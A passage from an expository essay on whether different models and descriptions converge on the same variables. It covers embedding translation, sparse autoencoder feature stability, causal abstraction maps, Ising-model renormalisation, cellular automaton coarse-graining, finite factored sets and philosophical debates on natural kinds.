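Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Some of their figures don't fit this well. Within categories, agreement between the two kinds was 77–85% of the level between vision models. Between the averages of categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar vision models. By this measure, the two kinds agreed about as well on details within a category as on how the categories relate to one another.

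### Translating embeddings without pairs

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their internal spaces without being told which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They trained each translator on a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages. The translator maps both models' vectors into a shared space and back out again. Training rewards it for four things:

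- Translated vectors look like real ones from the target model.
- A vector translated to the other model and back returns to where it started.
- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model also stays the same.
- Passages that were similar before translation are similar afterwards.

Translators were tested by checking whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to the model's vectors for 8,191 other passages.

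| Test | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|
| Models built on different networks, ordinary text | 82–100% |
| Same models, medical records | 1–60% |
| From text models to CLIP, trained on images and captions | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to text models | 0–72% |

The first row is impressive because matching the vectors without translation almost never worked for these models. The table leaves out pairs where both models were built on a network called BERT. Those pairs matched 99–100% of the time on ordinary text without translation, so they provide little evidence about convergence.

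The method also has practical limits. A translator trained on only 10,000 vectors from one of the models ranked the correct passage first 1% of the time, compared with 81% for one trained on 50,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

A successful translation is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because it is possible only if the arrangement of the points contains enough information to match them. Natural latents would guarantee that some translation exists if the learners divided the data the same way. The models here did so, since each vector represented a whole passage of English.

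### What the models already share

All these comparisons use units that people chose. People decided what to photograph and which details to put in the caption, and researchers treated each image and its caption as one item. A language model produces a vector for every token, but the standard test averages these into one vector per caption. This coarse-graining hides most differences in how models represent parts of a sentence, so two models could get a high score even if they divide the sentence into very different latent variables.

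The models' inputs also have much in common. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that the vocabularies of most tokenizer families overlap substantially, often by more than 60%. Some developers reuse whole tokenizers. According to *TokSuite*, Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and the Pythia models use GPT-NeoX's.

The training task seems to matter as well. In *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026), six language models from five developers, all trained to predict the next token, had a median similarity of 0.907 with one another on a version of CKA corrected for chance. Their median similarity to models that fill in hidden words was 0.390. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

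Models of molecules and materials are harder to explain this way. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports significant alignment among 59 models, some of which receive molecules as strings of characters and others as three-dimensional positions of atoms. These inputs differ far more than two tokenizers do. But the models are still compared molecule by molecule, and significant alignment can be far from complete, as the score of 0.16 for images and text shows.

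Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that systems become alike to the extent that they develop under similar constraints, and that they needn't approach a single best representation. An *Umwelt* is the world as a particular animal perceives it. Their hypothesis and the hypothesis that systems approach a single best representation both predict that models with similar data and tasks will agree, so researchers need to change one condition at a time to distinguish the two hypotheses.

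### Changing only the input units

Few studies change only the input units and then compare the representations. *TokSuite*'s 14 models would suit such a comparison, but the paper measured their behaviour instead. *FlexiViT* compared representations across patch sizes, but within a single network trained on all of them. Fu and colleagues found that the tokenizer can determine whether networks trained on addition develop the same periodic embeddings.

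Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One read ordinary tokens, while the other read fixed groups of four bytes. The token model predicted text better and recalled more facts (16.5% against 7.0%). After both were trained to manipulate characters, the byte model did better at that task (53.7% against 40.0%). The units affected what the models could do, although each model was trained only once. The main comparison covers predictions and task scores, so it doesn't show how similar the models' representations were.

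A byte model can form larger units by itself. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, had a transformer that reads single bytes copy strings of words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, its attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and returned to the same position while the model wrote several letters. The researchers then averaged the states within spans of about four bytes and ran 7 of the model's 28 layers on these averages alone. Performance stayed close to normal without retraining. The same averaging badly hurt the performance of a model that reads ordinary tokens.

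This suggests that models can learn word-like units without a tokenizer, but extra embeddings for common groups of bytes helped the byte model. For the first 30% of training, it also received averages of four consecutive bytes, which may have prepared it for the later test. The test was harsher for the token model because compressing the text fourfold probably merged several words at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore show that a byte model develops some of the structure that tokens provide, but not that the two models represent words in the same way.

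Other models process text as an image. *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023) compares one with BERT. Like BERT, the pixel model learned to represent a word differently depending on its context, but its distinctions were coarser. Its input representations of random words were also more similar than BERT's, because they all pass through the same layer for processing image patches, while BERT looks up a separate vector for each token. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) encodes the same sentences as tokens, bytes or strips of an image, which could support a closer comparison.

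### Features found inside one model

Even with a single model, researchers have to choose variables to describe its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of features, called a dictionary, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Many researchers hope that these features are the model's own latent variables. If they are, training the autoencoder again from a different random start, or seed, should produce the same features.

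Models often learn different representations, even when trained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3, and only 30% of the features recurred across random seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

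The share of features that recur across training runs depends heavily on how many the autoencoder may use at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run could predict which features would recur, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

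The size of the dictionary can also change what a feature means. Suppose a network adds a vector a to its activation when coin U lands heads, and a vector b, at right angles to a, when coin V does. A dictionary with room for two features can use a and b, but needs both when both coins land heads. A dictionary with room for three can include a + b as its third feature, so it never needs more than one at a time. If training rewards using fewer features at a time, the larger dictionary will learn this third feature. The feature a then means "only U is heads" instead of "U is heads", although the network hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure comes from comparing dictionaries of the same size, so it doesn't include this effect.

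*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes features that differ between seeds but span the same regions of the activation space. In the coin example, one run might find a and b while another finds two different vectors in the same plane. Each pair then re-encodes the other, and only the plane is reproducible.

Runs can also agree because of how researchers set them up. *Aligned Training* (2026) presents a training method that makes features more stable across seeds. It also reports that an earlier method, the archetypal autoencoder, appeared stable because its runs started from the same initial values.

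A plausible description doesn't show that a feature is real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also tested autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Few of the autoencoders' features recurred across seeds, but an automatic method for describing features could still give them high scores.

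## What survives a change of variables

The comparisons between models all held some variables fixed, such as the photographs and captions that researchers had already matched. If we fix nothing and allow any re-encoding that keeps different labels for different states, very little about a probability distribution stays the same.

### A coin and an unreliable gauge

Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a gauge reports the right result 80% of the time. There are four possible states:

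| Coin | Report | Is the report correct? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | yes | 0.4 |
| tails | tails | yes | 0.4 |
| heads | tails | no | 0.1 |
| tails | heads | no | 0.1 |

Any two of the first three columns identify the state. The coin and the report are fair bits with 1 bit of entropy each. Together they have 1.722 bits, so they share 0.278 bits. The coin and the correctness of the report are independent. For example, heads with a correct report has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

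A re-encoding of whole states can give any state any label. A property therefore survives every re-encoding only if it depends on the list of probabilities alone, which here is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Total entropy survives, but independence and abstractions defined by it, such as natural latents, do not.

Continuous variables are even more flexible. We can replace each person's height with its percentile, and each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two new numbers are independent, however closely height and weight were related. Anyone who knows the original distribution can still recover both measurements from them. So we need to restrict the choice of variables before we can learn anything about the system from their independence.

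Correctness is defined by comparing the report with the coin, but that doesn't make it the artificial variable. Someone who starts with the coin and correctness can define the report by comparing those two, just as a speaker of Nelson Goodman's invented language can define "green" from "grue" and "bleen". Goodman was concerned with prediction. Every emerald that people examined before the chosen date was green, so every one was also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. Goodman's answer was to prefer words that people have already used in successful predictions, which is reasonable but relies on the history of a language as well as on evidence about emeralds.

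### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers who look for an algorithm inside a neural network have a similar freedom to choose variables. They re-encode a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and treat part of the result as one of the algorithm's variables. They then copy that part from one run into another, undo the re-encoding, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

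Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
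- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that each state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. Whenever someone copies part of one state into another, the map sends the result to a point that the later layers turn into the right answer.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They gave language models with 31 to 410 million parameters sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names recur. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained networks with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, since those networks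 can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained.

The match failed, however, when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data. In another task, about whether pairs of objects are equal, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their non-linear map was still too simple for that algorithm.

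Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, while those who allow any map will find whatever algorithm they look for.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, carrying out a computation is trivial. Geiger et al. accept this conclusion for a minimal sense of "carrying out", because even a contrived map lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they think an explanation should also help predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child is using a general notion of sameness, the skill should carry over to arrows.

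By this standard, a map that fails on new names explains little. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. This seems the right test, but someone still has to decide which new cases belong to the same task. This is Goodman's puzzle again, because a contrived description of the old cases implies its own way of continuing them.

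### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps isn't enough to solve the problem with unrestricted maps. Its thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output.

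We can use invented numbers to see how a linear map makes this neuron appear to control the verb. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be the model's position along a direction that controls the verb's number, where positive values make the verb plural and negative values make it singular. Suppose n is −1 for both subjects. We keep g but replace n with n − 1.5g, which is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 for the man. If we copy the woman's g into the man's sentence and hold n − 1.5g at 0.5, n becomes 2 and the verb turns plural. The intervention changed n because we held n − 1.5g fixed instead of n, just as setting C alone moved both particles in Spirtes's example.

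Researchers had proposed that language models add two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one. In Llama 3.1, Sutter and colleagues found a linear map under which copying this variable changed the answers as expected. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 81. But when they removed the two directions involved, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model apparently doesn't depend on those directions, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

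The theorem behind these results requires one direction that clearly separates the inputs and another that steers the output. It covers all invertible linear maps, and a stricter version covers rotations. Restricting the map can therefore rule out the most extreme matches without guaranteeing that the rest describe what the network does.

### What each restriction preserves

How much survives depends on which re-encodings we allow:

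| Allowed re-encodings | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any relabelling of whole states | The list of probabilities |
| Any relabelling within each block of variables | Mutual information and natural latents between the blocks |
| Any invertible linear map of a network's activations | The classes that a linear probe can separate |
| Rotations of the activations | Distances between states, and the classes that a linear probe can separate |

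A constructive abstraction gives each macro-variable its own cluster of micro-variables. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that, for a given set of blocks, a re-encoding preserves every such abstraction if and only if it re-encodes each block separately and then at most moves the variables to new positions. We also have to keep track of which variables now belong to which concept.

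A change of variables can turn a simple intervention into a new causal mechanism. Suppose we jam the coin's gauge so that it always reports heads. If our variables are the coin and the report, we have set the report to a constant. If they are the coin and whether the report is correct, we have made correctness depend on the coin, because the report is now correct exactly when the coin shows heads.

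A re-encoding that mixes blocks must break some abstraction, but it can leave a particular one intact. Suppose the first of two blocks contains two bits, and its macro-variable is whether they differ. If we flip both bits whenever a certain bit in the second block is 1, we mix the blocks, but the first macro-variable doesn't change. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions block by block between separately trained networks, and the intended effects were roughly the same. These guarantees, which assume the blocks are already given, explain why many of the methods in earlier sections tolerate relabelling within a variable, as causal feature learning does for images.

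### Blocks of spins in a magnet

Physicists have found quantities that stay the same when the blocks and the rule for summarising them change. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each point of a grid has a spin that is either up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to agree, especially at low temperatures. In renormalisation, physicists replace each block of spins with a single spin, work out how the new spins influence one another, and repeat the process.

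A one-dimensional chain is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose neighbouring spins have a correlation of 0.9, so that spins r steps apart have a correlation of 0.9 to the power r. We divide the chain into blocks of three and try three rules:

| What we record for each block | Correlation between adjacent blocks | Correlation between blocks two apart |
|---|---|---|
| The middle spin | 0.729 | 0.531 |
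| The majority of the three | 0.737 | 0.537 |
| Whether the first two spins agree | 0 | 0 |

The middle spin and the majority have different correlations, but with either rule the correlation shrinks by the same factor, 0.9³ = 0.729, for each further block. The correlation length, the distance over which correlations fade, is a property of the chain. A rule that uses only the spins inside each block can change the unit in which we measure that distance, but can't increase the distance itself.

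Recording only whether pairs of spins agree fails because it discards what distant blocks have in common. If we flip every spin in a block, the record stays the same. In this chain, whether one pair agrees is also independent of whether another pair does, so the records of distant blocks are uncorrelated.

In a two-dimensional grid, the correlation length ξ grows without limit as the temperature T approaches a critical value T_c:

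ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν)

The number ν is a critical exponent, and in this model it equals 1. Suppose we use blocks b spins wide. Measured in blocks, the correlation length is now b times smaller, so the block spins behave like a magnet further from its critical point. If each step multiplies the distance from the critical point by λ, then

λ^(−ν) = 1/b, and therefore ν = ln b / ln λ

For blocks two spins wide, λ has to be 2 under any rule that works. Different rules can give different interaction strengths between block spins, and they usually add weak interactions between more distant blocks, but they all have to give the same exponent.

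Changing the grid doesn't change the exponent ν either. The critical temperature, in units of the interaction strength, is about 2.27 for a square grid and 3.64 for a triangular one, but ν is 1 for both. Physicists call this universality. It also holds across quite different materials. Fluids near their critical points, for example, have the same exponents as a three-dimensional Ising magnet.

The condition that the rule works is important. Keeping one spin per block, for example, works in the chain but fails in the two-dimensional grid. At the critical temperature, correlations between distant spins fall as r^(−1/4). If we keep every second spin in each direction, the correlation between spins a given number of grid steps apart drops by about 16% each time, so the pattern never reproduces itself and the calculation can't settle on a critical point. A majority vote can avoid this because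 averaging within a block removes some of the noise.

Taking a majority vote in each block of spins fails when neighbouring spins tend to disagree. At low temperatures, such a system forms one of two chessboard patterns. In either pattern, every two-by-two block contains two up spins and two down spins, so every vote is a tie. Reversing the sign of every other spin before voting fixes this. The resulting variable captures the order in this system, though it would look as contrived as "grue" in an ordinary magnet.

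So the exponents don't depend on the exact rule, but the physicist still has to group neighbouring spins and know what kind of order to preserve. The exponents also describe only a system's behaviour near its critical point, and they don't identify one set of block variables as correct.

### Two simple laws for one automaton

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched through the possible summaries, which removed the need for physical judgement. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update their colours at each step by the same rule. In the 256 simplest ones, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

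The researchers replaced each block of N cells with one cell. They accepted a summary only if running the automaton for N steps and then summarising gave exactly the same result as summarising first and then running a coarser automaton for one step. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every two-colour summary except the two that give all blocks the same colour, which leaves 65,534 for blocks of four. They also searched for summaries that keep more colours, and in total found a coarser version of 240 of the 256 automata. They suspect that the other 16 would work with larger blocks.

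One automaton can have several exact summaries that behave very differently. In rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The patterns look random. If we colour a block of three black only when all three cells are black, we get rule 128, in which black regions shrink at a constant rate. If we use blocks of six and merge only the patterns whose differences soon die out, we get an automaton with 62 colours that keeps all the long-term complexity.

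Rule 110 is a starker case, because it can carry out any computation. One five-cell pattern can appear in its starting row but never afterwards. If we colour that pattern black and all others white, the summary is white from the first step onwards. This summary passes the exact test but leaves out nearly everything of interest.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that whether a detail is redundant can depend on what we want the coarse description to capture. Requiring a summary to be exact therefore restricts the choice less than it might seem to. They found one regularity, that no summary of a simple automaton was complex, but no equivalent of a critical exponent, a number on which all the acceptable summaries agree.

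### Starting from states instead of variables

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) tries to do without a given list of variables by starting with a finite set of states and considering every way of dividing it into classes.

A factorisation is a set of such divisions, called factors, with the property that choosing one class from each factor always leaves exactly one state. The four states of the gauge have four factorisations:

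- the coin and the report
- the coin and correctness
- the report and correctness
- a single factor that separates all four states

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which we can compute it. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and one comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If the factors are the coin and correctness, the coin comes before the report, because the coin's history contains only the coin and the report's history contains both factors.

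In a probability distribution on a factored set, the factors are independent. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every such distribution, and that the same holds for conditional orthogonality and conditional independence. This makes it possible to infer an order in time from independencies, provided that they aren't coincidences.

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the gauge is still right 80% of the time. The four states now have probabilities 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. The coin and correctness are independent of each other, but the report is statistically dependent on each. Only one of the three two-factor descriptions fits, and it puts the coin before the report, so we have recovered a plausible order from the probabilities of four unlabelled states.

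With the fair coin, correctness is independent of the coin and, separately, of the report, so two descriptions fit, one that puts the coin first and one that puts the report first. At least one of these independencies must be a coincidence, but the probabilities don't show which. If the four outcomes had probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, no two-factor description would fit.

This is progress on the problem of variable choice, since the analyst no longer has to supply a list of variables, but someone still has to supply the states. If a careful observer records the gauge's last state as two states, there are five states instead of four. Because 5 is prime, the recorded states can then be factorised only as a single factor. An analyst could get around this by positing a larger set of hidden states, but that is also a choice about how to describe the system.

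The method also assumes that independent factors are the right starting point. The search quickly becomes hard, since a set of 12 states has 13,638,241 factorisations. Garrabrant leaves infinite sets for later work.

### Does the world have its own divisions?

Once we have chosen which re-encodings to allow, we can work out mathematically what survives them, but philosophers disagree about whether the world itself makes some re-encodings better than others. David Lewis thought it does. He wrote, in a line quoted in Sam Page's *Carving Nature at its Inherent Joints*, that properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well", but he argued that a small elite of natural properties mark real similarities. He expected physics to discover the most natural ones, such as mass and charge, and allowed that others could be natural to a lesser degree.

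Theodore Sider later extended this idea from properties to the whole structure of a description, including its logic. He imagines a world that is half red and half blue, whose inhabitants ignore the color boundary and divide the world along a different line. Everything they say about it could be true, but Sider thinks they would still miss something. On this view, "all emeralds are grue" is a worse description than "all emeralds are green", even for emeralds that fit both.

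The main difficulty is finding out which properties are natural. Catherine Elgin objects that properties count as natural only by contributing to successful science, so naturalness is a result of inquiry and can't guide it. Page compares the problem to finding the key for a lock whose inside nobody can see. We know a key fits when the lock opens, but there seems to be no comparable sign that a set of divisions fits the world. Scientific success doesn't seem to be a reliable sign, since theories built on phlogiston and the ether also had successes, and useful concepts such as "mountain" don't require sharp natural boundaries.

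Page suggests that no independent sign could exist in principle. That is a strong argument against claiming to know the true divisions, but it doesn't show that there are none. A more practical problem is that mass and charge are too far removed from most cases researchers argue about. For example, they don't help a doctor decide whether to use total cholesterol or LDL and HDL.

In a 2016 article on variable choice that is closer to such cases, James Woodward looks for criteria that make variables good for causal reasoning, without assuming that one set is uniquely correct. He favours variables that people could in principle set one at a time, in any combination, and whose manipulation has a definite effect on the others. The counts of black pixels in two overlapping halves of a grid fail the first criterion, and total cholesterol fails the second. These failures are facts about the systems,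 even though the criteria come from our interest in causes. But several sets of variables can meet both criteria, as the positions of Spirtes's particles and the variables C and D both do, so preferring the positions requires a further argument, such as the one from locality.

Others think that useful divisions depend mainly on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of Wentworth's work, describes a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores for making the inner square black and the rim white. If both must use short programs, the first will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second will use "inner square" and "rim". The players see the same pixels and have the same abilities, but they have different goals. A player with unlimited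 memory could store an instruction for every pixel and wouldn't need either pair of concepts.

The game illustrates well how goals can determine abstractions, but it leaves little room for patterns in the world to do so. Each round starts from a random arrangement, so the pixels have no pattern to discover, and nearly all the structure comes from the scoring rules. In a world with its own regularities, two players with different goals might both need to learn them.

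A commenter on the essay makes this case. He or she concedes that weak or specialised systems may use different abstractions, but predicts that systems with broad abilities will draw on the same limited set, because other abstractions are less efficient to use. For example, humans can't see infrared or microwaves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. The commenter also accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable systems with different goals and constraints didn't converge. The infrared example supports the idea that senses don't permanently fix concepts. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the people who built instruments to detect infrared had much the same goals as everyone else.
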